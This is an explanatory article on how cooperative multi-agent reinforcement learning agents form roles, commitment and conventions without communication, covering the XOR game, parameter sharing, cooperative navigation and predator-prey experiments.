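# Implicit coordination in learned multi-agent policies: roles, commitment and adaptation without communication

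## Teams of learning agents and coordination without messages

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error. It acts, receives a numerical reward, and shifts towards the actions that brought more reward. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents learn in one environment, so each agent's reward depends on what the others do. Applications include robot teams, traffic control, power grids and games. In the cooperative branch of the field, every agent in a team receives the same reward. Agents trained this way often divide a task among themselves even though they cannot send each other messages. For example, one agent heads for a job and another takes the job that is left. To an observer, they seem to have read each other's intentions, but it is hard to establish whether anything like that happens inside them.

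### The problem a team has to solve

A policy is the learned rule an agent uses to choose its next action from what it observes and, if it has memory, what it remembers. In current work the policy is usually a neural network, and learning means adjusting its weights. An episode is one run of the task from start to finish, and a trajectory is the recorded sequence of its states, observations, actions and rewards. Shared reward means that every member of the team receives the same score, regardless of who earned it.

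The usual mathematical model of such a task has an unwieldy name, the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. Amato (2024), in *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, lays it out as follows. At every time step the environment is in some state. Each agent gets an observation, which as a rule reveals only part of that state, and all the agents act at the same moment. Their combined actions, together with the state, set the odds for the next state and fix a single reward for the whole team. A solution is a set of policies, one per agent, that earns the most reward on average:

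$$\pi^{*}=\arg\max_{\pi_1,\dots,\pi_N}\ \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}R(s_t,\mathbf{a}_t)\right],\qquad a^i_t\sim\pi_i(\cdot\mid h^i_t)$$

In this formula $s_t$ is the state at time $t$, $\mathbf{a}_t$ the actions of all $N$ agents, $R$ the shared reward, and $\gamma$ a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The expression on the right means that agent $i$ draws its action from its own policy $\pi_i$, which takes in only the agent's own history $h^i_t$: the observations it has received and the actions it has taken so far. To act well, an agent therefore has to allow for both the hidden part of the world and what its teammates will do. In *Remembering the Markov Property in Cooperative MARL*, Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues (2025) sum this up in two slogans: "if you can't see, you must remember" for a single agent, and "if you can't see, you must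 predict" for a team.

Exact solutions are out of reach for all but tiny problems. Amato calculates that four agents, each with four actions and five possible observations, have roughly $10^{23{,}517{,}968}$ joint policies at a history length of ten steps. In practice, researchers settle for policies that do well, some of them very simple. A reactive policy, for example, uses only the current observation. Amato warns that reactive policies can be arbitrarily worse than policies with memory, though they do fine where the past adds nothing useful.

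If every agent could see the full state, coordination would be much easier, since each could work out the best joint plan and carry out its own part. The agents would still need a way to choose between equally good plans. Suppose two agents must each press a left or a right button, and the team scores only if both press the same one. Both pressing left is as good as both pressing right. Amato describes the same structure in abstract form, as a case where agents that have learned correct values for their own actions can still fail to act together. Something outside the task has to break the tie, and in a trained team, chance events during training can do so.

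### How training ties the agents together

In independent learning, each agent updates its policy from its own observations and actions plus the team reward, and treats its teammates as part of the environment. This environment keeps changing because the teammates are learning too. For example, an agent may learn early on that the right-hand job is usually free, but that experience becomes outdated once a teammate learns to take the job. In *Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments*, Lowe, Wu and colleagues (2017) identified this change as one reason ordinary single-agent algorithms do badly in groups.

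Lowe and colleagues' algorithm, MADDPG (multi-agent deep deterministic policy gradient), uses centralised training with decentralised execution, in which the algorithm may use information during training that no agent will have later. Each agent has two networks. The actor is the agent's policy and receives only that agent's own observation. The critic estimates future reward from the actions of every agent, and can also use all their observations. Once all the actions are known, the probabilities of the next state no longer depend on changes in the agents' policies, which makes the critic's training more stable. After training, only the actors are used. The extra information does not always help. Amato points out that, under mild assumptions, actor-critic methods with centralised and with independent critics are theoretically the same, and that they often perform about equally well in experiments.

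In parameter sharing, all agents in a team use one network, so every agent's experience trains the same weights. The agents can still behave differently because they observe different things, and designers can add each agent's index to the input so that the network can learn different behaviour for different agents. Amato counts parameter sharing as a form of centralised training. He also notes that the standard implementations of independent PPO use it, so agents trained with a method called "independent" may not have learned separately.

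None of these set-ups needs a message channel during the episode, but agents that train together for tens of thousands of episodes can still adapt to each other's peculiarities. Banning messages at execution therefore doesn't establish how much of the coordination was already in the weights before the episode began.

### Cooperative navigation

Much of the evidence about implicit coordination comes from one small task, cooperative navigation, which Lowe and colleagues used as one of their tests of MADDPG. Agents move on a flat surface and must together cover a set of landmarks without colliding. The usual version has three agents and three landmarks. In the maintained software version, Farama Foundation's *Simple Spread*, an episode lasts 25 steps by default and each agent has five actions: move left, right, up or down, or do nothing. The observation has room for communication signals, but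 agents have no action for sending them.

The reward at each step is

$$r=-\sum_{j}\min_{i} d_{ij}-c$$

where $d_{ij}$ is the distance between agent $i$ and landmark $j$, and $c$ is the number of collisions. Matiisen, Labash and colleagues (2018), in *Do deep reinforcement learning agents model intentions?*, print this formula without the first minus sign, which would reward the agents for staying away from the landmarks. That is a slip. *Decentralized Multi-Agents by Imitation of a Centralized Controller* (2019) gives the correct sign, and the task code in OpenRL's *simple spread* subtracts each distance.

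Take a case with numbers. Two agents overlap on landmark 1, the third sits on landmark 2, and landmark 3 is one unit from the nearest agent. The reward is −(0 + 0 + 1) − 1 = −2. If either of the two overlapping agents moves over to landmark 3, the reward rises to 0. Which of them goes makes no difference to the final score. There are six ways to pair three agents with three landmarks, and once everybody has arrived all six score the same, although some cost more on the way because the journeys are longer. A shared reward like this one can split a team into roles without naming any. (The Farama version departs a little from the pure case: by default it charges collisions to the agents involved, and gives that private part and the shared part equal weight.)

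In Matiisen and colleagues' set-up, each agent observes 14 numbers: its own velocity and position, and the relative positions of the three landmarks and its two teammates. It does not observe its teammates' velocities or policies. Because the movement actions are accelerations, a moving agent carries momentum, and a single observation does not show which way a teammate is going. An agent with memory can work out a teammate's direction by comparing two observations, but a reactive policy has only the current one.

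### From messages to movement

Agents coordinate implicitly when their actions fit together without a message channel. This is near one end of a range, and at the other end agents send each other their plans. In *Communicating Plans, Not Percepts* (2025), each agent predicts its own near-future trajectory and sends a compressed version to its teammates, so they don't have to infer its plan from its movements. Amato notes that if messages were instant, free and noiseless, it would be optimal for agents to share all their observations at every step, and the team could then be treated as a single-controller problem.

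Agents can also affect each other through a shared environment. *Harnessing Implicit Cooperation* (2026) describes local electricity markets in which an agent can learn to treat a sharp rise in price as a sign that a neighbour is discharging stored energy, and hold back its own capacity. Movement can convey intent too. *Multi-Agent Embodied Autonomous Driving (MAEAD)* (2026), a survey of driving systems, notes that a slight deceleration can signal that a driver means to yield.

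Breazeal and colleagues, who work on robots that cooperate with people, define implicit communication in terms of intent, as "conveying information that is inherent in behavior but which is not deliberately communicated". In *Multi-Agent Curricula and Emergent Implicit Signaling*, Grupen, Lee and Selman (2022) object that applying this definition to artificial agents would first require ascribing mental states to them. They studied teams of pursuers chasing a faster evader, and classified communication by what a pursuer observes. Communication is explicit if the pursuer's input contains a message that its teammate chose to send, and implicit if it contains only the teammate's position. By this criterion, agents in cooperative navigation communicate implicitly, through their movement.

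Such signals are ambiguous because, as *Communication Methods in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out, every action also serves the task. An observer has to separate deliberate cues from ordinary side effects, and an agent that changes its path to signal its intentions may do its own job worse. Some designers therefore give agents a dedicated component for modelling teammates. The one in *Think How Your Teammates Think* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2025) models what a teammate perceives, believes and will do, using local observation and no messages. An ordinary policy network has no such component, but it may still contain a partner model, meaning information about a teammate's goal, ability or habits that the agent uses when it acts. Any such model is a by-product of training on the reward.

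A team can also coordinate implicitly with no information passing between its members during the episode, because training has already fixed who does what.

### Describing behaviour without assuming a mind

Researchers describe teams with several words that come from talk about people, and it helps to link these words to things an observer can find in trajectories.

A role is a lasting pattern of behaviour that differs from a teammate's and complements it. For example, an agent has a role if it covers landmark 3 in nearly every episode while its teammates cover the other two. It may coordinate just as well without a role, by choosing its landmark in each episode based on where it starts.

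Commitment is the point after which an agent keeps to one target or subtask. In a 25-step episode, for example, an agent might keep changing course until step 8 and then head for the same landmark for the rest of the episode. An agent can look committed without having promised or decided anything, because it may simply be moving too fast to turn in time. An observer can locate the point of commitment only after seeing the rest of the trajectory.

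Adaptation is a change in one agent's behaviour caused by a change in a teammate's behaviour. This causal requirement makes it the hardest of these terms to establish. Two agents whose movements correlate may both be responding to the same layout of landmarks, so a claim of adaptation needs a comparison with what the agent would have done if its teammate had acted differently.

A convention is one of several equally good ways of coordinating. In a team of learning agents, training history determines which one the team adopts. Driving on the left is an everyday example of a convention. In cooperative navigation, a fixed pairing of agents with landmarks is a convention if training from different random starting weights could just as well have produced a different pairing.

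### Habit, reaction or inference

In a hypothetical episode, agent B goes to landmark 1, C to landmark 2, and A to landmark 3, without collisions or hesitation. At least three different mechanisms inside A could produce its trajectory.

The simplest possibility is a fixed habit. A goes to landmark 3 wherever it lies, because it happened to do so early in training and its teammates learned to leave that landmark alone. A's choice does not depend on B's behaviour. In the extreme case such a policy is open-loop, meaning that the agent acts without observing the world or its teammates and uses at most the time step and its own identity. If landmarks change place between episodes, however, A would at least have to see its target. Habit is a serious candidate. Matiisen and colleagues found that their agents developed favourite landmarks, and Tessera and colleagues, in their 2025 paper, argue that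 common algorithms succeed by relying on simple conventions that bypass observation and memory.

Alternatively, A may react to visible positions and events. It heads for a landmark with nobody near it and swerves when another agent comes close. Its policy uses B's position as it would use a wall's, without representing where B is going.

Or A may use intention-reading, inferring B's goal from B's behaviour and acting on that inference. For example, if B is moving towards landmark 1, A may infer that B will end up there and treat landmark 3 as free.

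All of these look alike as long as B behaves as it did in training, but they look different when B does something else. Suppose that in training B nearly always covered landmark 1 and A landmark 3.

| What B does | If A has a habit | If A reacts | If A infers B's goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| B heads for landmark 3 from the start | A goes to landmark 3 too, and landmark 1 stays empty | A turns away when B's position triggers it, typically once B is close to landmark 3 | A turns away as soon as B's movement points to landmark 3, even if B is still far off |
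| B reaches the same spot by a different route | A acts as before | A acts as before | A may act differently, if the route suggests another goal |
| B disappears from A's view halfway | A acts as before | A loses its cue and may pick a landmark that B has taken | A can go on acting on B's last apparent goal, if it has memory |

Reaction and inference are harder to separate than the table suggests. Positions early in an episode are already evidence about goals, since an agent that starts beside landmark 1 will probably end there. A reactive policy can use this regularity to turn away long before B arrives anywhere, which looks like foresight. The policy might map B's position directly to an action or first estimate B's destination, and the two could be indistinguishable from outside. Dependence on B's route is better evidence of inference, because a policy without memory cannot distinguish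 routes that lead to the same current observation. But A might use memory only to track B's velocity, and responding to velocity is still a reaction. The case for inference is stronger if A responds in the same way to quite different movements that indicate the same goal, and differently to similar movements that indicate different goals.

The mechanisms can also occur together. An agent might choose its landmark by habit but avoid collisions by reacting to other agents. A test that measured only swerving would then overstate how much the agent's choice of landmark responds to the others.

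Task scores are weak evidence that agents infer which landmark to cover. Lowe and colleagues wrote that their agents "learn to infer the landmark they must cover", but on this task they measured only distance and collisions. Agents trained with MADDPG ended slightly closer to the landmarks than agents trained with its single-agent counterpart, and in the two-agent version they collided roughly half as often. These are real gains in coordination, but agents that always went to the same landmarks and were good at avoiding collisions could also have produced them.

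The distinction may matter little in practice for a team that always stays together, and habit can even be an advantage. Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues (2026) observe in *Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL* that policies which rely on conventions may hold up well when sensors are noisy or partly blocked, but may fail when the other agents change. Trained teams often do fail with unfamiliar agents, and many intended uses involve such agents. Matiisen and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car changing lanes, which cannot assume that other cars run the same version of its software or are driven by software at all. If its policy is a habit fitted to its training partners, the car will pull out where those partners always left a gap. If it reacts, it will brake once another vehicle has moved into the space. If the driver behind slows down to let it in, the car can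 use that information only by connecting the movement with what the driver is about to do.

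## Theory: why a shared reward splits identical agents into roles

In cooperative navigation, the team scores more when its members do different things. The smallest task with this property has two agents and two jobs, A and B. Both agents choose a job at the same time, and the team scores 1 if they choose different jobs and 0 if they choose the same one. The agents observe nothing and don't move, so the only problem is who does which job. *Revisiting Some Common Practices in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2022) calls this the XOR game, after the logical operation that is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true.

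### Why the even split does not last

Let $p$ be the probability that agent 1 chooses A, and $q$ the probability that agent 2 does. The team scores when agent 1 takes A and agent 2 takes B, or the other way round, so the expected reward is

$$J=p(1-q)+q(1-p)=p+q-2pq$$

If both agents toss a fair coin, $J$ is 1/2. To see what happens near this even split, write $p=\tfrac12+x$ and $q=\tfrac12+y$, so that $x$ and $y$ measure how far each agent leans towards A. The expression then shrinks to

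$$J=\tfrac12-2xy$$

If both agents lean towards the same job, $x$ and $y$ have the same sign and the team does worse than it would if each agent chose by flipping a coin. If they lean towards different jobs, the team does better.

Learning by gradient ascent changes each agent's probability in proportion to how much the change would raise $J$:

$$\frac{dx}{dt}=-2y,\qquad \frac{dy}{dt}=-2x$$

Each agent's change depends only on its teammate's lean. For example, if agent 2 leans slightly towards A, then $y$ is positive, $x$ falls, and agent 1 drifts towards B. That drift in turn pushes agent 2 further towards A. Subtracting and adding the two equations gives

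$$\frac{d(x-y)}{dt}=2(x-y),\qquad \frac{d(x+y)}{dt}=-2(x+y)$$

The difference between the agents therefore grows exponentially, while any lean they have in common dies away.

Suppose agent 1 starts at $p=0.51$ and agent 2 at exactly 0.5. After about 2.3 units of time, agent 1 almost always chooses A and agent 2 almost always chooses B. If agent 1 starts at 0.501, a tenth as far from 0.5, the split takes about 3.5 units. If it starts at 0.49, agent 1 ends up with B and agent 2 with A. A small chance difference in the starting probabilities is enough to decide which agent takes which role, and the reward is the same either way.

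In practice, a policy network usually produces scores that the algorithm converts into probabilities, which changes the speed of the drift near the even split but not its direction. The algorithm also estimates the gradient from sampled actions, and the noise in that estimate can create the first difference between the agents even if both start at exactly 1/2. The first time agent 1 happens to take A while agent 2 takes B and the team earns the reward, the update makes agent 1 more likely to take A and agent 2 more likely to take B.

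*For Learning in Symmetric Teams, Local Optima are Global Nash Equilibria* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2022) describes the same situation with two self-driving taxis and two groups of passengers, one going home and one going to work. The taxis earn 2 if they serve different groups and 1 if they both drive to the same place, so this is the XOR game with 1 added to every score. Coin-tossing is the best the taxis can do if both must use the same probabilities. It is also a Nash equilibrium, meaning neither taxi can gain by changing its policy alone. The paper proves more generally that, in a shared-reward game, if interchangeable players use the same strategy and no small change made by all of them together helps, then no single player can gain by deviating.

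Even so, the formula for $J$ shows that this point is unstable. With $y=0$, the reward is 1/2 whatever $x$ is, so agent 1 neither gains nor loses by leaning, but once it has leaned, agent 2 can gain. An engineer who retrains one agent in such a team while holding the other fixed will therefore see no improvement, because at least two agents have to change.

Emmons and colleagues also proved that, for a broad class of games, these symmetric solutions survive small changes by several players at once only if nobody randomises. In their simulations with two to five players, between 36% and 60% of randomly generated games had a best symmetric solution that was unstable in this sense. None of the games that gave the highest scores to players who all chose the same action had one. The simulated games were one-shot payoff tables, so the percentages are a poor guide to how often a navigation task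 or a video game has such a solution, but they suggest that the XOR game is not unusual.

### One policy for both agents

Parameter sharing removes the difference that gradient ascent would amplify. If two memoryless agents use one policy and observe the same thing, then $q=p$ and the expected reward is $2p(1-p)$, which is never more than 1/2. Fu and colleagues prove this bound and show that agents with separate policies can learn to score 1. Starting from $p=0.9$, where the shared policy earns 0.18, training raises the expected reward to 1/2 and then stops. It stops because every successful round contains one A and one B, so at $p=1/2$ the updates that make A and B more likely act on the same weights and cancel out.

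More data or a larger network would not help. The agents need independent randomness even to reach 1/2, because under a deterministic shared policy both always choose the same job and the team scores 0.

The maximum chance of success falls as the team grows. With $n$ agents and $n$ jobs, a shared memoryless policy does best by choosing uniformly at random if the agents' observations don't distinguish them. Every job then gets exactly one agent with probability $n!/n^n$, which is 1/2 for two agents, 2/9 for three and 3/32 for four. Fu and colleagues trained agents with separate policies on the four-agent version, where 24 of the 256 possible joint choices succeed. The agents always settled on a single one of the 24.

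Sharing a policy is harmless, and may even help, when the task requires agents to act alike. In the earlier example of two agents that must press the same button, a shared policy that always presses left scores 1. For agents with separate policies, this matching game is equivalent to the XOR game, because swapping the names of one agent's actions turns either game into the other. The two games are very different for agents that share a policy, because they can easily agree on a common action but have difficulty agreeing on a division of labour.

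### What breaks the tie

The most direct remedy is to tell each agent which one it is. According to *Revisiting Parameter Sharing in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), parameter sharing dates to work by Tan in 1993, and researchers began adding an agent's identity to the input of a shared deep network in 2016 and 2017. In the XOR game, the network can then learn to have agent 1 take A and agent 2 take B.

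Fu and colleagues tested this remedy in a grid world called Bridge. Two agents start in mirror-image positions and must swap places across a bridge too narrow for both, so one has to wait while the other crosses. The task is a multi-step version of the XOR game, with "cross" and "wait" as the two jobs. Over three runs, a shared policy without identity labels averaged −0.64, while a shared policy with labels and a pair of separate policies both reached the best possible reward of −0.48.

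Results from the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, a more complex benchmark, are harder to interpret. Its agents already see different parts of the battlefield, so a gain from labels need not come from breaking a tie. In one battle scenario, labels raised the shared network's median win rate from 35.3% to 89.1%, but in another the rate was 90.6% with labels and 92.3% without. Separate networks did worse than labelled shared ones on most maps with many agents, with a median win rate as low as 13.0% in the second scenario. Fu and colleagues attribute this to model size, since separate networks have more weights to train and each learns from less data.

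Different observations can also break the tie, and they usually do for agents that move. A shared policy can contain the rule "the agent further left takes the left-hand job", so two agents following the same rule go to different places. But positions help only if the agents can tell them apart. Two agents facing each other in a symmetrical room may receive identical observations.

Identical agents without labels can still split into roles by using chance and memory. Suppose the XOR game lasts 25 rounds, and both agents follow the rule "choose at random until a round succeeds, then repeat that choice". On average they lose one round before they first differ, and after that they score every time. They earn about 24 points, against 12.5 for agents that choose at random throughout. Both use the same policy, but their histories differ as soon as their random choices do. Economists know this device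 from repeated games such as those in *Breaking the Symmetry*, where players randomise at first and then apply a common rule that keeps their actions different once chance has separated them. Kuzmics, Palfrey and Rogers (2012), in *Symmetric play in repeated allocation games*, found that requiring patient players to use the same strategy essentially does not restrict the payoffs they can reach. The bound of 1/2 therefore applies only to agents that share a policy and have neither memory nor observations that tell them apart.

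### Focal points and conventions

After their first success, the agents could swap jobs every round instead of repeating their choices, and they would score just as well. But if one agent repeats and the other swaps, they collide in the next round. *Breaking the Symmetry* describes this as a higher-level coordination problem, because the players must settle on how to use history before they can use it to choose between jobs. A shared network solves this automatically because both agents run the same rule, while agents with separate networks have to learn compatible rules.

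People often solve such problems by noticing that one option stands out. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling called such an option a focal point. In his best-known example, two people have to meet in New York but have not arranged a place, and many of those he asked chose the information booth at Grand Central Station. The booth works because each person can expect the other to find it obvious, even though nothing in the payoffs favours it.

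Past success can make an option stand out in the same way. *Learning How to Cooperate* (Haller and Crawford, 1990) analyses repeated coordination games between players with identical preferences, and gives examples in which the players use precedents as focal points to reach and maintain coordination. In the 25-round game, the first successful round is such a precedent.

In *Convention* (1969), the philosopher David Lewis built on Schelling's work to define a convention as a regularity in how people handle a recurring coordination problem. People follow it because they expect others to, and they would have followed a different regularity if the others had. Lewis also required that all this be common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, knows that the others know it, and so on.

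A pair of trained networks can satisfy the behavioural part of this definition without the rest. Neither agent in the XOR game needs to expect anything. Agent 1 takes A because its weights make A likely, and training produced those weights because agent 2 was drifting towards B. Calling a trained team's behaviour a "convention" therefore doesn't imply shared knowledge. Tessera and colleagues found that separate networks can settle on high-scoring arrangements even without observations.

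*The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems* (Claus and Boutilier, 1998) shows such arrangements forming between two agents in a matching game, where the reward was 10 if they chose corresponding actions and 0 otherwise. One kind of learner, the independent learner, kept a running estimate of the reward from each of its own actions and ignored the other agent. The other kind, the joint-action learner, estimated the value of every pair of actions and also counted how often its teammate had chosen each action.

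When independent learners chose at random throughout, they learned the same average value, 5, for both actions. When they increasingly favoured actions that had brought higher rewards so far, they coordinated within about 50 rounds. They settled on each of the two solutions in about half of the trials, as expected if chance decides. Joint-action learners also kept an explicit record of their teammate's behaviour, but this helped only slightly in this game.

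Chance can lead agents to a stable division of labour that was the easiest to learn but doesn't give the highest reward. Claus and Boutilier added a penalty for certain mismatches and a third, safer option with a lower reward than the best ones. Early in training, when both agents are still trying things out, the good actions are often paired with the wrong partner action and incur the penalty. Both agents then learn to avoid those actions and choose the safe option. This happened more often with heavier penalties. Once both agents have settled on the safe option, neither can do better by switching alone, so more training of the same kind won't help.

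### Commitment within an episode

Agents that move can use their positions in place of memory. Suppose two agents start at 0 on a line, with landmarks at −5 and +5, and each moves one unit left or right at every step. Both follow the same reactive policy. While they are on the same spot, each moves left or right at random. Once they are apart, the agent on the left heads for −5 and the one on the right heads for +5.

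As long as they are tied, the agents have an even chance of stepping in opposite directions, so they separate after two steps on average. The chance that they are still together after five steps is 1 in 32. If they separate on the first step, they stand at −1 and +1. Keeping to the nearer landmarks takes four further steps each, or 8 in total. Swapping landmarks takes six each, or 12 in total. In general, after $k$ steps apart, the two options cost

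$$\text{keep}=10-2k,\qquad \text{swap}=10+2k$$

The gap is $4k$ wherever on the line the agents separated, so each step increases the disadvantage of changing targets. The reward in cooperative navigation penalises a swap even more, because it penalises distance at every step. For agents at −1 and +1, the total penalty is 12 if they keep their targets and 30 if they swap, not counting any penalty for colliding in the middle.

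In the resulting trajectory, the agents part on the same step, so neither chooses first. Neither turns back, because a rule about who is further left is applied afresh at every step. This is commitment in the behavioural sense, but it isn't stored anywhere in the agents. An observer could still easily describe the trajectory as a series of decisions, in which the agents hesitate, one decides to go left, and the other sees this and takes the remaining landmark.

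The same rule can produce adaptation. If someone moved the left-hand agent to the other side of its teammate, both agents would immediately change targets. The teammate would adapt using only the agents' current positions, without estimating where either agent is going.

Agents that start in different places do not need a random phase, but they do need to compare positions. If each headed for the nearest landmark, two agents at 1 and 2 would both go to +5, so the policy needs a rule based on their order to send one of them the longer way to −5. Three agents on a plane have no single left-to-right order, so a shared policy has to learn something more complicated.

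In this model, agents can also commit without having lasting roles. Over many episodes with a tied start, both agents commit every time, but each goes left in about half of the episodes. Agents with separate policies can keep the same division of labour across episodes, as in the XOR game. When Matiisen and colleagues gave their agents one shared network, the agents no longer had favourite landmarks, but the trained team became much worse at covering all the landmarks.

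### When specialisation pays

In the XOR game, being different is the entire task. In most tasks it is only sometimes useful, and whether it pays depends partly on how the reward adds up the agents' work. Amir, Bettini and Prorok (2025), in *When Is Diversity Rewarded in Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning?*, worked out a test for this. Each agent divides a fixed budget of effort among several tasks. An inner function combines the agents' efforts on a task into a score for that task, and an outer function combines the task scores into the team's reward. The heterogeneity gain is the best reward available to agents that may divide their effort differently, minus the best reward available if all must divide it in the same way:

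$$\Delta R=R_{\text{het}}-R_{\text{hom}}$$

The XOR game fits this scheme. Each job counts only its most committed agent, so the inner function is a maximum. The team needs both jobs done, so the outer function is a minimum. Two identical agents that must each pick one job leave the other undone and score 0, while different agents score 1, which gives a gain of 1. If agents can split their effort, identical agents can put half into each job and score 1/2, and the gain falls to 1/2. (That half comes from half-done jobs, whereas the half earned by coin-tossing comes from succeeding half of the time.) For two agents and two jobs, the formulas give these gains:

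| What the reward asks for | Inner and outer function | Gain if effort can be split | Gain if each agent picks one job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every job needs one fully committed agent | maximum, minimum | 1/2 | 1 |
| Each job with a committed agent adds credit | maximum, mean | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Every job needs enough total effort | mean, minimum | 0 | 1/2 |
| One agent on one job is enough | maximum, maximum | 0 | 0 |
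| Everyone must work on every job | minimum, minimum | 0 | 0 |

In general, the gain depends on how the inner function treats unequal effort. The function is strictly Schur-convex if a task scores higher when the same total effort comes unequally from its agents. In that case, if the outer function also rises whenever any task score rises, identical agents earn less reward than agents that differ could, unless the best option is for all of them to work on a single task. The inner function is Schur-concave if a task never scores lower when its agents contribute the same total more equally, and the gain is then zero.

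Cooperative navigation resembles the second row of the table, because each landmark counts only its nearest agent and the reward adds up the landmarks. The match is loose, since being close to one landmark does not quite use up a budget of effort. Amir and colleagues therefore also trained agents on a navigation task, with efforts computed from the agents' distances to several goals. As the theory predicts for effort that can be split, only the reward rules in the first two rows gave different agents an advantage. This advantage disappeared when agents sharing one network could observe more, including each other, because they could then act differently. A reward for acting differently is therefore not by itself a reason to give agents separate networks.

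The physical layout of a task can also favour specialists. *Predicting Multi-Agent Specialization via Task Parallelizability* (Mieczkowski, Mon-Williams et al., 2025) studies this in Overcooked-AI, a simulated kitchen where two agents make and deliver soups. The agents can work as generalists, each making whole soups, or as specialists, with one fetching ingredients while the other serves. The reward depends only on how many soups they deliver, not on who makes them. But if the kitchen has only one pot or a narrow passage, two generalists get in each other's way.

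To predict when this matters, Mieczkowski and colleagues adapted Amdahl's law, a formula from computing for how much faster a job runs on several processors when parts of it cannot run side by side. For two agents, their predicted speed-up is

$$S=\frac{1}{\sum_i f_i/s_i}$$

where $f_i$ is the fraction of the work that goes into subtask $i$, and $s_i$ is 2 if both agents can do it at once and 1 if they can't. Suppose 40% of the work happens at a single pot and the rest has no bottleneck. Then $S=1/(0.4+0.3)$, or about 1.43. Without the bottleneck it would be 2. The lower the figure, the less two generalists gain from working side by side, and the stronger the case for specialists.

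They trained pairs of agents in 3,200 different kitchens and measured how much the two agents' mixes of actions differed, from 0 for identical to 1 for no overlap. The predicted speed-up correlated with this measure at −0.486 on average, so agents tended to specialise more where parallel work was harder. In a smaller experiment, with every kitchen on a 5-by-5 grid, the correlation strengthened to −0.667. Both analyses used only the best-scoring training run for each set-up, so they describe successful teams and provide little evidence of how reliably training produces them. The formula also doesn't account for agents that switch roles as needed, which may be the most interesting kind of coordination.

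Agents specialised more in larger kitchens, even after Mieczkowski and colleagues had allowed for the bottlenecks, and they often became specialists where generalists would in theory have been faster. Mieczkowski and colleagues suggest that specialists have less to learn, because they can stick to a few routes and workstations without exploring the rest of the kitchen. If so, some roles in trained teams exist because they made learning easier, even though the team would deliver more soup without them.

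## Training experiments: when roles appear and when they do not

A shared reward can lead agents to behave differently from one another, but it doesn't guarantee useful roles. Learning can stop at an even mixture of behaviours or settle on a division of labour that the task doesn't require. Researchers study what happens in practice by varying the training conditions and comparing how the agents behave afterwards.

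### Predators chasing one prey

Tsutsui, Tanaka and colleagues (2024), in *Collaborative hunting in artificial agents with deep reinforcement learning*, trained simulated predators to catch a single prey that was also learning. The game belongs to the same family as cooperative navigation. Agents are disks that accelerate across a square field, choosing a new action every tenth of a second, and a hunt lasts up to 30 seconds. A predator earns 1 point for touching the prey and loses 1 for leaving the field. The prey loses 1 point for being touched or for leaving the field.

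Each agent had its own network and learned independently, using a version of deep Q-learning. In this method, a network estimates the future reward from each action, and the agent takes the action with the highest estimate. The agents had no memory, so their policies were reactive. But they observed each other's velocities as well as positions, so a single observation showed which way everyone was moving.

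Tsutsui and colleagues varied the number of predators (one, two or three), their acceleration relative to the prey's (120%, 100% or 80%), and whether a catch earned a point for only the predator that touched the prey (individual reward) or for every predator (shared reward). The two reward schemes are identical when there is only one predator, so this gives 15 combinations.

How much the predators gained from teamwork depended on their speed. A lone predator at least as fast as the prey succeeded in 99% of hunts, and extra predators only shortened the hunt a little. Tsutsui and colleagues therefore looked for roles only among the slow predators, which rarely succeeded alone. There is little direct evidence on whether fast teams also had roles. Fast teams' hunts ended so quickly that maps of the agents' positions mostly reflected where they had started, as Tsutsui and colleagues told the paper's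 reviewers.

Two slow predators should catch more prey than one even if they ignore each other, simply because there are two chances of success. If a lone predator succeeds in a proportion $H_1$ of hunts, then $n$ predators hunting independently should succeed in

$$H_n=1-(1-H_1)^n$$

For example, if a lone predator succeeds in 20% of hunts, two hunting independently should succeed in $1-0.8^2$, or 36%, and three in about 49%. A higher figure means that the predators help each other in some way. Slow predators did much better than this baseline in every combination except two predators with individual reward.

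The baseline is a weak test of teamwork, however. It assumes that the prey is equally good at escaping from one predator and from several, although a second predator may hamper it just by taking up space. The evaluation also counted a hunt as a success if the prey left the field, which could happen when several predators crowded it, although training had not rewarded the predators for this.

### Chasers and blockers

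Tsutsui and colleagues divided the field into 1,600 squares and counted how often each agent was in each square over 1,000 hunts. They correlated each predator's counts with the prey's. A predator that follows the prey everywhere has a correlation close to 1, and one that spends its time elsewhere has a correlation near 0.

| Slow predators | Predator 1 | Predator 2 | Predator 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
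| One | 0.95 | – | – |
| Two, individual reward | 0.83 | 0.78 | – |
| Two, shared reward | 0.65 | 0.01 | – |
| Three, individual reward | 0.41 | 0.56 | 0.45 |
| Three, shared reward | 0.17 | 0.54 | 0.03 |

Both predators in a pair followed the prey when they were rewarded individually, but when they shared the reward, one still followed it and the other stayed mostly in a few places. Tsutsui and colleagues call the first a chaser and the second a blocker, because the blocker waits where the prey is likely to flee.

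Pairs with shared reward caught the prey more often and more quickly than pairs with individual reward, so a correlation near zero is unlikely to come from a predator that had learned nothing useful. In two example hunts from the same starting positions, the predators with shared reward caught the prey in 3 seconds, while those with individual reward failed to catch it in 30.

An invented example shows why shared reward matters. Suppose two chasers succeed in 40% of hunts and each makes half of the catches. If one of them blocks instead, the pair succeeds in 70% of hunts, but the remaining chaser makes six of every seven catches. If each agent earns one point only for its own catches, the blocker's average falls from 0.2 to 0.1 points per hunt, so training pushes it back towards chasing. If both agents earn one point for every catch, the blocker's average rises from 0.4 to 0.7.

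The predators mostly kept their roles from hunt to hunt but could swap them when the situation required it. The experiment doesn't establish how reliably repeated training would produce roles such as the blocker, because the ten random seeds used in the evaluation determined only the starting positions. The very small error bars therefore measure only how consistently a trained team performed.

With three predators, the team with individual reward did about as well as the one with shared reward. Under individual reward, none of the three correlations was near zero, so no predator specialised in waiting as clearly as the blocker in the pair did. Tsutsui and colleagues suggest that sharing made little difference because the field has edges, and a predator pursuing its own catch can use an edge and the other predators' movements to cut off the prey's escape.

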